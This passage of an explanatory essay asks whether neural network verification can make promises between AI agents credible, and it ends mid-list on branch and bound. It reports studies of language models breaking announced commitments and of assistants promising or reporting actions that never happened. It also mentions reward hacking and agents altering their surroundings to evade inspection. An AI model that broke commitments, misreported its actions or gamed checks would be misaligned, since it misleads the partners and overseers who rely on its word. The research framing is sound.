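# Can neural network verification support binding commitments between AI agents?

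## Commitments between AI agents and what would have to be verified

Neural network verification means proving that a network's outputs satisfy a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Most of the work concerns single systems, such as image classifiers that should not change their answer when a few pixels change, or networks that steer aircraft away from each other. The same kind of proof might also help when one AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, makes a promise and another agent has to decide whether to rely on it.

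### A deal that each side gains by breaking

Suppose two delivery companies each use an AI agent to load their vans. Each company's vans pass streets where the other has parcels to drop, so both would save money by carrying each other's parcels. But carrying the other's parcels takes time, so each company does best if the other carries its parcels while it leaves the other's in the depot.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the standard payoffs, a company that receives help without giving it gets the temptation payoff, T = 5. If both companies help, each gets R = 3, and if neither helps, each gets P = 1. A company that gives help without receiving it gets S = 0.

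| | B carries | B does not carry |
|---|---|---|
| **A carries** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A does not carry** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A earns more by not carrying, whether B carries (5 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0), and the same holds for B. Two agents that each maximise their own payoff in a single round therefore get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had carried.

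Language models play such games much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas of this kind and told each model to maximise its own points. The newer models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly always refused to cooperate in a single round, while only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07. Letting players first vote on a contract that set payments according to their actions raised the average to 0.80. Letting them hand their move to a mediator with a published plan gave 0.70, and repeating the game with the same partner gave 0.59. When partners changed between rounds, showing players their partners' past conduct gave 0.32 at best.

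With the two best performers, the rules of the experiment carried out what the players had agreed, so no player could accept a contract and then keep the money. Agents for two delivery companies have no experimenter to carry out their agreements.

### Promises, credible promises and binding commitments

B's agent could promise to carry A's parcels, but the promise by itself changes none of the payoffs in the table. A promise is credible if the other party has good reason to believe that the agent making it will keep it, and it is a binding commitment if that agent can no longer break it.

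A commitment can be credible without being binding. For example, people believe the promises of a shop with a long record of honest dealing, even though the shop remains free to break them. A binding commitment can also lack credibility, as when a state builds a system that retaliates automatically but tells nobody about it. The system binds the state but doesn't deter anyone. For a deal to go through, A needs credibility, so a binding commitment helps A only to the extent that A can see that it binds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines credibility slightly differently, calling a commitment credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through, whether or not their belief is well founded.

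A language model's promise is, on its own, weak evidence of what the model will do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models which action they had publicly announced and then let them choose in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. A model arguably has no reason to honour an announcement it did not write, but in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let groups of five agents write their own announcements over ten rounds. The rate of broken announcements depended almost entirely on the combination of model and game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 61.9% in another, while Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% in a game about a crowded bar.

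Not every broken announcement was exploitative. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. But a partner who had relied on the announcement would still have planned wrongly. When the experimenters mixed models from different companies, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

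An agent can also break a promise without meaning to. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that tell a user "I will remind you tomorrow" when nothing in their software will run tomorrow. In 45.9% of responses, four small open-weight models, given no tools and no description of their own set-up, either promised something they could not do or reported an action that had not happened. A frontier model did so in 4.4%. Knowing that the assistant meant what it wrote would not help the user in these cases.

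People solve the problem with commitment devices, which are external arrangements for enforcing promises. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts, and suggests connecting AI agents to these devices or designing new ones for them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, and hardware. Most of these need a court, a bank or a community that remembers past conduct. A proof about the agent itself would be attractive where no such institution is available or where a court would act too late.

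The ability to commit also creates risks. An agent that can bind itself to a trade can perhaps bind itself to a threat, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of extortion, brinkmanship and mistaken commitments that cannot be undone.

### How sure the recipient has to be

A recipient rarely needs certainty. Let the vans leave at different times, A's in the morning and B's in the afternoon, and let B's agent promise to carry A's parcels if A has carried B's. A can rely on the promise or stay out of the deal. Staying out yields P. Relying yields R if B keeps the promise and S if B breaks it. If A thinks that B will keep it with probability p, relying is better on average when

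pR + (1 − p)S > P,

which rearranges to

p > (P − S) / (R − S).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (1 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 1/3. A should take the deal even if it expects B to break almost two promises in three, because A loses less if B breaks its promise than it gains if B keeps it.

If A's parcels instead contain vaccine that spoils when left in the depot overnight, so that S is −1000, the threshold becomes 1001/1003, or about 0.998. The reason is easier to see from the share of broken promises that A can tolerate. This share is (R − P) / (R − S), the gain from the deal divided by the difference between the good and bad outcomes.

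| Payoff S if the promise fails | Probability p that A needs | Broken promises A can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 2 in 3 |
| −10 | 0.846 | 2 in 13 |
| −100 | 0.981 | 2 in 103 |
| −1000 | 0.998 | 2 in 1003 |

Reputation or a few trial runs can be enough for small deals, but large deals soon require more evidence than a track record can provide. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the game where Shi and colleagues found no breaches. Even if those had been independent trials, which they were not, they would show with 95% confidence only that the true breach rate is below about 0.3%. The vaccine deal requires a rate below 0.2%, which would take about 1,500 trials without a breach to establish. The trials would also have to resemble the deal closely, because the same model broke most of its announcements in a different game. A proof that covers every input in a stated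 set would not depend on which inputs had been sampled.

The formula assumes that A cares only about average payoffs and that staying out is A's only alternative to cooperating. If both vans leave at the same moment, A can do better by carrying nothing and letting B carry. That earns more than cooperating at every value of p, since T exceeds R and P exceeds S. Even certainty that B will keep its promise is therefore not enough to make A cooperate unless something also ties A's conduct to B's.

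### Networks, policies and verifiers

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts with one that has a single input x. It doubles x and adds 1, then replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. In symbols,

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1).

The numbers 2 and 1 are the network's weights (strictly, the added number is a "bias"), and training adjusts such numbers until the outputs are useful. Real networks have many inputs and may have billions of weights. They arrange the arithmetic in layers, each of which multiplies, adds and then applies a bend like the one at zero. An engineer cannot predict what a network will do just by reading its weights.

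A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into an action. In the delivery example, the policy could be a network that takes the free space in the van, the weight of a parcel and the time of day, and outputs two scores, one for "load" and one for "leave". The agent takes the action with the higher score.

No one can prove that such a network is right in general. As Albarghouthi points out, there is no mathematical definition of correctly recognising a cat, so there is nothing for a proof of full correctness to match. What one can often define is a property, a precise condition on the outputs for all inputs in a given set. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

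if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y,

where X is the input domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For Albarghouthi's network one can claim that inputs between 0 and 1 give outputs between 1 and 3. The proof takes a line: doubling a number between 0 and 1 and adding 1 gives a number between 1 and 3, and the bend at zero leaves positive numbers alone. That settles infinitely many inputs at once. It settles nothing about x = 2, where the output is 5. For the delivery network, X might contain every observation in which the van is at least a fifth empty and the parcel weighs under 20 kilograms, and Y every pair of scores in which "load" beats "leave".

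A verifier is a program that takes the network, X and Y, and tries to prove the property or find an input that violates it. It returns one of three answers: the property holds, the property is violated, or the verifier could not decide. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they compute limits on the network's possible values, and limits that are too loose can fail to prove a true property (*FAME*, 2026).

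An unsound verifier harms the recipient of a promise, who relies on a false guarantee, while an incomplete one harms an honest promiser, who cannot show that its network does what it should. The field's annual competition penalises unsoundness far more heavily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none and a wrong answer lost 150. By the same arithmetic as A's threshold, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right. When two tools disagreed, the organisers asked for the offending input from the tool that reported a violation, because anyone can check a violation by running the network on that input, whereas there is no such quick test for a claim that a property holds.

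### Leskelä's doubt and a reader's reply

In 2020 Anni Leskelä of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, surveyed ways advanced AI systems might make credible promises to each other. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* sets three requirements for any approach. It must be able to express a wide range of promises, not depend on one particular AI design, and cost less than the deals are worth. None of the candidates clearly meets all three. A powerful arbitrator that inspects every agent would be expensive. Simple automatic devices are easy to understand but too crude for most trades. Reputation becomes less reliable as stakes rise, since an agent can behave well in small matters while it waits for a large one.

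The oldest idea in the survey is that agents could read each other's source code. Leskelä doubts that this will carry over to systems produced by large-scale training, which may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, or more so, since humans at least share an evolutionary history. The survey compares the problem to understanding the nematode *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped the connections of its 302 neurons but still cannot explain most of what it does. Leskelä says that advanced agents might rebuild themselves in a more transparent form to win more trade, but adds that an agent could first change something in its surroundings and then submit to inspection with nothing left to hide.

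A reader commenting on the forum version, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, disagreed. The reader had once thought that inspecting a network was pointless because the agent could modify itself or build a successor, but now argued that, in at least some situations, verifying a neural network's behaviour is enough for a credible commitment if the agent binds itself in advance to using that network, for instance through a blockchain. The reader also questioned the nematode example. Biologists have the worm's wiring diagram but, as far as the reader knew, not the strengths of the connections, so they cannot simulate its behaviour, whereas anyone with an artificial network's weights can run it on any input.

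The agents in the reader's reply need to know less than Leskelä's, which try to learn what another mind intends. They need only a fact about the outputs of one fixed network on one set of inputs, and a verifier can sometimes establish that without anyone understanding the network. The reader seems right about this, and the nematode is a poor guide to what a verifier can do. But much of the reply depends on the condition that a party "binds itself in advance". Leskelä raises the same difficulty about delegation: sending a representative with different incentives helps only if others can already see that the principal will not overrule it. Similarly, a company's proof about one network is of no use to its partner if the company then lets a different network load the vans.

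### Four conditions

If a proof about a network is to turn B's promise into one that A can rely on, four things must hold.

1. **B can write the promise as a property of the network.** "Load the partner's parcel when the van is a fifth empty" qualifies if free space is among the inputs. "Treat the partner fairly" does not. Even a good property concerns only outputs: the network may choose "load" while the loading machine is out of order, much like the assistants that promised reminders no software would send.
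2. **A verifier can prove the property for a network of that size.** If it runs out of time or answers "unknown", A knows no more than before, however well the network behaves.
3. **The proof covers the network that goes on acting.** B's company could retrain the network, replace it or add software that overrides it. Cryptographic commitments, which fix a file without revealing it, and protected hardware, which reports what program it is running, are attempts to rule this out.
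4. **A can check all this and condition its own conduct on the result.** A needs evidence that it can examine, or an examiner that it trusts. It also needs a policy that carries B's parcels when the evidence is good and keeps its own van back otherwise. If B's promise in turn depends on A's, each is waiting for the other, a problem that game theorists study under the name of program equilibrium.

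A's threshold applies to the four combined. In the vaccine deal, a flawless proof is of little use if A believes there is a 1% chance that the company has swapped the network for one that leaves the parcels behind, because that chance alone is five times what A can tolerate.

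## Which promises can be written as properties of a neural network

B's promise has to take the form

for all x in X, f(x) satisfies ψ,

where X is the input domain and ψ the condition on the output. In the delivery example, let m(x) be the network's score for "load" minus its score for "leave", so that the van takes the parcel when m(x) is above zero. Verifiers can handle several kinds of property, and each could express a different promise.

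| Kind of property | Formula | Promise it could express |
|---|---|---|
| Rule over a region | for all x in X, m(x) > 0 | "I load your parcel whenever my van is a fifth empty and the parcel weighs under 20 kg." |
| Local robustness | for all x′ within ε of x, m(x′) has the same sign as m(x) | "A small error in the scales won't change my decision about this parcel." |
| Monotonicity | for all x, x′ in X that differ only in x′ having more free space, m(x′) ≥ m(x) | "More room never makes me less willing." |
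| Equal treatment | for all x in X, m(x) and m(s(x)) have the same sign, where s swaps the parcel's owner | "I treat your parcels like my own." |
| Non-interference | for all x, x′ in X that differ only in secret inputs, m(x) = m(x′) | "I don't use the customer list you showed me." |
| Equivalence | for all x in X, the old and new networks make the same decision | "After retraining I will decide these cases as before." |
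| Limit over time | for all starting states in X and all times up to T, the state stays safe | "For the next minute I will keep my distance from your van." |

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the property of interest for classifiers is often that the label stays the same, which is robustness. Robustness alone makes a poor promise, because a network that leaves every parcel in the depot is perfectly robust. That network is also monotone and treats both owners alike, and its output does not depend on the customer list. Only the rule over a region requires the network to load anything, so the other promises are worth little to A unless B makes that one too.

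### Getting the formula right

Monotonicity, equal treatment and non-interference each compare two runs of the same network. Until recently, the standard language for writing verification queries could refer to only one network at a time, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Users worked around this by merging two copies into one file, so the file they verified was not the file they ran. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a new version of the language that lets a user declare a second copy of a network, or a retrained network with the same structure.

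These three comparisons are not necessarily harder to verify than a rule over a region. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that, for ReLU networks, they all belong to the same worst-case complexity class as such a rule. A company can also train its network to keep its promise. *SMiLE* (2025) presents a method that trains networks for monotonicity, fairness or robustness and certifies an upper limit on how badly the trained network can violate the property, so a limit of zero means the property holds.

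A formula can be stricter than the promise. Wurm warns that exact non-interference is the wrong requirement for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail the test, usually by a margin too small to matter. People want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret, but Wurm's formal version of this is a level harder to decide. A could instead use a fixed tolerance, such as requiring that m(x) and m(x′) never differ by more than 0.01, which stays in the easier class.

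A formula can also be empty. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the annual competition, the user describes a violation and the verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. B would describe an observation in which the van is a fifth empty, the parcel is light and "leave" scores at least as high as "load". If B also wrote, by mistake or on purpose, that the van is full, no observation would fit and any network would pass. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves limits on the software around an AI agent, describes a similar gap in its own checks. A can easily protect itself by asking for an example of an input in X.

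### Conduct over time

Suppose that B's agent also drives the van and promises to keep a safe distance from A's van. The network outputs an acceleration, but the distance also depends on the brakes, the speed of both vans and what A's driver does. The verifier therefore needs a model of the surroundings, a rule g that gives the next state from the present state and the network's output:

x(t + 1) = g(x(t), f(x(t))).

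The property is then that x(t) stays in a safe set for every starting state in X and every t up to T. The proof covers the network and g together. If g overestimates how well the brakes work, the vans can collide even though the proof is correct.

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly friendly competition on problems of this kind. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on twelve benchmarks, including these:

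| Task | Network | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance behind a braking car | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Drive a simple car to a target | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 10 s | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 3 hidden layers of 64 neurons | 5 s | One tool proved it in 33 s and one in 58 minutes; a third could not decide |
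| Steer a robot round an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 hidden layers of 64 neurons | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 s; a third could not |
| The same task, training for robustness | 2 hidden layers of 64 neurons | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Keep to a speed limit while docking a spacecraft | 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 40 s | No tool proved it |

No network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The results were essentially the same as in 2025. In the docking task, simulations suggest the controller behaves correctly, but one of the tools, JuliaReach, could prove this only after halving the range of starting speeds. The robot results are more encouraging for B, which can choose a training method that makes its promise easier to prove.

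The proofs also depend heavily on how the network's surroundings are modelled. Three tools proved that a network controls a pendulum as required. The fourth, immrax, found a violation because it modelled the network as adjusting its output continuously, whereas the others held each output for a twentieth of a second. In another benchmark, networks advise a pilot how to avoid a second aircraft. Three tools proved that a pilot's aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second stays clear if the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that the advice allows. It doesn't stay clear if the pilot always chooses the worst of them. The networks are the same in both cases, so a recipient has to know how the proof assumes the pilot will respond.

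Verifiers can handle much larger environments if these have a helpful structure, such as monotone dynamics, in which a higher starting state never leads to a lower one later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) used a method that requires this structure to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The neural network in that work serves as the certificate rather than as an agent. The certificate is a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones.

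### Agents with memory

The ARCH controllers respond only to the present state, but an agent that bargains or trades usually has to remember what happened earlier. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verified recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state h from one step to the next:

(action, new h) = r(observation, h).

They wrote the properties in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, and ◇φ means that it holds at some step. With a limit on the number of steps, B could promise

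□(A has carried a parcel → ◇≤5 B carries one),

that is, whenever A has carried a parcel, B carries one within five steps.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that when piecewise-linear functions can describe a network and its surroundings, an algorithm can determine whether any given formula holds, provided the formula covers a fixed number of steps. No algorithm can do this for every formula without such a limit. A would want a deadline anyway, because if B promises only to carry a parcel "eventually", A can never show that B has broken its promise.

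Promises that something will always be true are harder to do without, and a verifier can sometimes prove them by finding an invariant. An invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step leads out of. If the promise holds in every state in the set, it always holds.

The networks in the experiments were small. Hosseini and colleagues proved, in 5 to 12 seconds, that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. With a single layer of 32 units, two of the four queries reached the 10,000-second time limit. Another network, with two layers of 32 units, landed a spacecraft. Checking the spacecraft's tilt one step ahead took at most 0.1 seconds, and checking it ten steps ahead took 396 to 553 seconds. When two or four agents shared an environment, the run time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.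 The simulators used trigonometric functions, which the experimenters replaced with approximations made of straight pieces, so the proofs apply to the approximations.

Ten steps might cover a short negotiation but not a year of deliveries. For anything that long, B would need an invariant.

### A bid limit, a budget and good faith

Suppose the two companies also buy spare parts at auction with money from a shared account, and B's agent does the bidding. A wants the agent to promise never to bid above 100, never to let total spending exceed 2,000, and never to deceive A.

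The bid limit constrains only the network's output: f(x) ≤ 100 for all x in X. It requires neither memory nor a model of the auction, and X can include every possible input. B can make the proof trivial by adding a final layer that outputs the smaller of f(x) and 100. A's remaining concern is whether the agent can bid by some other route.

The budget needs a running total. Let s be the amount spent so far, and suppose the network receives s as an input. B can then ask the verifier to prove that

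for all x, and all s from 0 to 2,000, f(x, s) ≤ 2,000 − s.

If the agent never pays more than it bids, its total after a purchase is at most s + (2,000 − s) = 2,000. Since the total starts at 0, it can never pass 2,000. The totals from 0 to 2,000 form an invariant, and the verifier only has to check a single step.

But the argument relies on a model of the account. Suppose the agent has spent 1,900 and bids 100 in each of two auctions that close at about the same time. Each bid obeys the rule, yet if the agent wins both, the total comes to 2,100. A 5% auction fee would also push the total over the limit. B can fix the property by counting open bids and fees as money already spent, provided someone anticipates them. If the network has to keep the total in its own memory instead, the verifier must also show that the hidden state always tracks the total correctly.

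"Do not deceive me" has no agreed formula. B could promise that whenever its agent reports a price, the figure equals the price paid. That rules out one sort of lie, but the agent could still mislead A with true statements or omissions. Whether A is deceived depends on what A comes to believe, which is not an output of B's network. *Containment Verification* also places truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation outside the reach of its method, because someone would have to interpret what the AI's output means. "Bargain in good faith" is no easier to formalize, since the same refusal can be honest hard bargaining or stalling.

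### Do the important promises lack a formula?

Arguably, most promises worth having resemble the last two. Nobody can define what a cat looks like, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if we could, we would probably not need a network to recognise one. Similarly, if the companies could write down what fair dealing requires in every situation, they could program it directly. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that a complete contract, one that specifies the right action in every state of the world, is infeasible for AI systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts, however, that designers can state a target explicitly for narrow tasks, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions.

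I think this argument overlooks the difference between describing a whole task and setting a limit on it. A partner in a deal often needs only the limit. Nobody has a formula for good driving, for example, but the ARCH benchmark defines the safe distance as 10 plus 1.4 times the car's speed.

Contracts between people similarly tend to replace broad promises with specific ones. Instead of promising to be a good partner, a supplier promises, for example, 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). That paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explains that contracts are nearly always incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some facts. *Law Informs Code* (2022) observes that incomplete contracts still work as commitment devices. B could likewise replace "bargain in good faith" with terms that a verifier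 can handle: it never withdraws an offer, never makes A a worse offer than the last, and answers within three rounds. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that securing only the parts of a computer system that people can define formally still greatly reduces what an AI agent could exploit.

A court can examine what a seller charged one customer but has trouble establishing what the seller would have charged another. A proof of equal treatment establishes this by comparing the network's outputs for both customers. Verified promises could therefore include some terms that people leave out of contracts as uncheckable.

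In other respects, a verified commitment does worse than an ordinary contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the pea contract, read literally, requires delivery even after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and payment even if the peas are rotten. People understand that neither is intended, and law and custom supply the missing terms. A verifier checks only the property it is given, so B has to foresee the hurricane and exclude it from X, or its network will still output promises to deliver peas that don't exist. People also leave contracts open on purpose, so that they can renegotiate or let a judge decide once more is known. A fixed network with a fixed proof doesn't allow this unless the parties build it in.

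An agent can also meet its terms as written while defeating their purpose. B's agent could satisfy all three good-faith terms while improving its offer by only a penny a round. A judge might call that bad faith, but the proof that the agent meets its terms would still hold. The risk is greater if B trained the agent to earn as much as it could within the limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing agent that was supposed to win races but scored more points by going in circles.

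Checkable terms are therefore a good substitute when A can lose only through a few actions that can be specified in a formula, such as paying a price or loading a parcel. They work poorly when A would lose by believing what B's agent tells it, since no list of forbidden statements covers every way to mislead. Even small omissions matter when the stakes are high. B may be able to prove that its network always loads the vaccine, but the vaccine still spoils if it travels next to a hot engine. If the terms omit a problem like this that occurs in one delivery out of 400, that alone exceeds the 2 failures in 1,003 that A can tolerate.

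## How a verifier proves a property of a neural network

A formula for B's promise helps A only if someone can show that B's network satisfies it. A verifier does this by calculating limits on the network's output for the whole input domain at once. If the lower limit is at least as high as the formula requires, the property holds.

### An agent that responds to a signature

Suppose B's agent decides whether to carry A's parcels on the basis of two numbers. The first, s, is 1 if A's agent has signed a promise to carry B's parcels, and 0 otherwise. The second, x, measures how much B would gain by leaving A's parcels behind, on a scale where 1 is the largest temptation that B's company expects. The agent cooperates when its score

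m = 2s − 0.5 − ReLU(2x − s) − ReLU(s − 2x)

is positive. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the bend at zero from the earlier example: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network has two hidden neurons, one for each ReLU.

B's promise is "if you have signed, I will cooperate whatever the temptation", or, as a property,

for all x in [0, 1], m > 0 when s = 1.

Setting s = 1 gives

m = 1.5 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x).

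A person can see that B's agent keeps this promise. The two ReLU terms add up to |2x − 1|, which is at most 1 on this domain, so m is at least 0.5. If A has not signed, m = −0.5 − 2x, and the agent defects at every x in the domain. But a verifier needs a procedure that also works for networks with thousands of neurons, where nobody can spot such a simplification.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the procedure that needs the least computation. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron, layer by layer. If a neuron computes z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, and each h lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, then z is lowest when every h with a positive weight is at l and every h with a negative weight is at u. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the verifier can apply it to both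 ends of the interval.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the same calculation with the centre μ and the radius r of each interval. For a layer with weights W and biases b,

new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

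For the signing agent with s = 1, it goes as follows:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 |
| 2x − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 − 2x | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(2x − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(1 − 2x) | 0 | 1 |
| m | 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 | 1.5 |

The verifier can conclude only that m is at least −0.5, so it has to return "unknown", although the promise is true. The bound is too loose because the last row combines the intervals of the two ReLUs as if they could vary independently. The first ReLU reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0, so they can never both be 1.

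The error tends to grow with depth, because each layer starts from limits that are already too wide. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) had to use intervals for some of the intermediate limits in an otherwise more precise method. This moved the final limits by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 with six layers. The limits were still valid, but limits that wide would rarely be enough to prove a property.

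B can avoid this problem by choosing a different network. For example, an agent with the score 2s − 0.5 − x makes the same decision as the signing agent for both values of s and every x in [0, 1]. Intervals prove its promise immediately, since its score when s = 1 is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Gowal and colleagues do something similar by adding the interval bound to the quantity that training minimises, which makes the bound fairly tight for the trained network. On handwritten digits, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, they reduced the verified error rate from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. This rate counts every test image that the network misclassifies or that lacks a proof of robustness.

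### Linear bounds

A more precise method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. Let l and u be the limits on the neuron's input z. There are three cases:

| Limits on z | Upper line | Lower line |
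|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | z | z |
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l < 0 < u | u(z − l)/(u − l) | az, for any a from 0 to 1 |

In the first two cases, the neuron's input stays on one side of the bend, and the lines match the ReLU exactly. In the third case, the neuron is called "unstable". Its upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. Its lower line passes through the origin.

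To find a lower limit on the score, the verifier works backwards from the output:

1. It writes the score as a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLUs.
2. It replaces each ReLU with a line. A ReLU with a negative weight gets its upper line, since a larger value would lower the score. A ReLU with a positive weight gets its lower line.
3. It substitutes the formula for each z in terms of the layer before.
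4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.
5. It finds the lowest value of the resulting linear function, which always occurs at a corner of the domain if the domain is a box.

For the signing agent, both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Both ReLUs have negative weights, so the verifier needs only upper lines:

ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ (2x − 1 + 1)/2 = x

ReLU(1 − 2x) ≤ (1 − 2x + 1)/2 = 1 − x

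Substituting these into the score gives

m ≥ 1.5 − x − (1 − x) = 0.5.

This proves the promise, and 0.5 happens to be the exact minimum. The two x terms cancel because both lines are functions of the same x. The interval method replaced each ReLU with the number 1, which left no x terms to cancel.

The extra precision takes more computation. The verifier needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines, and it finds them by running the same backward procedure from each layer in turn. For L layers of n neurons, the time grows as L²n³. This is much slower than using intervals but still manageable. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues computed limits for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

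### Choosing the slopes

The upper line of an unstable neuron is fixed, but the verifier may choose the slope a of the lower line, and a bad choice can make a true promise unprovable. Take a second agent that, once A has signed, cooperates when

0.7 + ReLU(2x − 1) − x

is positive. Up to x = 0.5 the ReLU is zero and the score is 0.7 − x. Beyond that the score is x − 0.3. The lowest value is therefore 0.2, at x = 0.5, and the agent always cooperates.

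Here the ReLU has a positive weight, so the verifier uses the lower line a(2x − 1):

score ≥ 0.7 + a(2x − 1) − x = (0.7 − a) + (2a − 1)x.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so it is lowest at x = 0 or at x = 1.

| Slope a | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = 1 | Lower limit on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Slopes 0 and 1 both give −0.3, the same as intervals. Any slope strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, such as 1/2, is enough to prove the promise. CROWN's standard rule sets the slope to 1 when u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. In this example the rule gives slope 1, so the proof fails.

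*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lets the verifier adjust the slopes, a method now known as α-CROWN. The verifier computes how the lower limit would change if each slope changed slightly, moves the slopes to raise the limit, and repeats. Here the limit is 0.7 − a, so a smaller slope is better. A single step from a = 1 to a = 0.6 raises the limit from −0.3 to 0.1, which is enough for the proof.

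Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, so a poor search can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. If B supplies the slopes along with the network, A can therefore recompute the limits without repeating the search or trusting the program that did it. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for proofs that hide the network's weights.

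The slopes in early layers also affect the limits l and u in later layers, and tighter limits allow tighter lines. By adjusting all the slopes together, α-CROWN can produce tighter bounds on the network's output than linear programming, a slower, standard way to optimise under linear constraints, when the linear program uses fixed values of l and u.

### Splitting into cases

The verifier can also split the problem at the bend instead of looking for a better line. For the second agent, it considers 2x − 1 < 0 and 2x − 1 ≥ 0 separately, and neither case needs an approximation. In the first case, the ReLU equals 0 and the score is 0.7 − x, which is above 0.2 because x is below 0.5. In the second case, the ReLU equals 2x − 1 and the score is x − 0.3, which is at least 0.2 because x is at least 0.5.

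Splitting also makes the interval method work for the signing agent. On [0, 0.5] the first ReLU is zero and the second is at most 1, so m ≥ 0.5, and the same bound holds on [0.5, 1] with the two ReLUs' roles reversed. For the second agent, the interval method needs more than one cut, because it still treats the ReLU and x as independent on each piece. A verifier that keeps halving the pieces on which it cannot prove the property ends up with four pieces.

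Branch and bound turns this into a general method:

1. Compute a lower limit on the score for the whole domain.
2. If the limit is positive, the property holds there.
3. If a trial input gives a score of zero or less, the property is false, and that input shows it.
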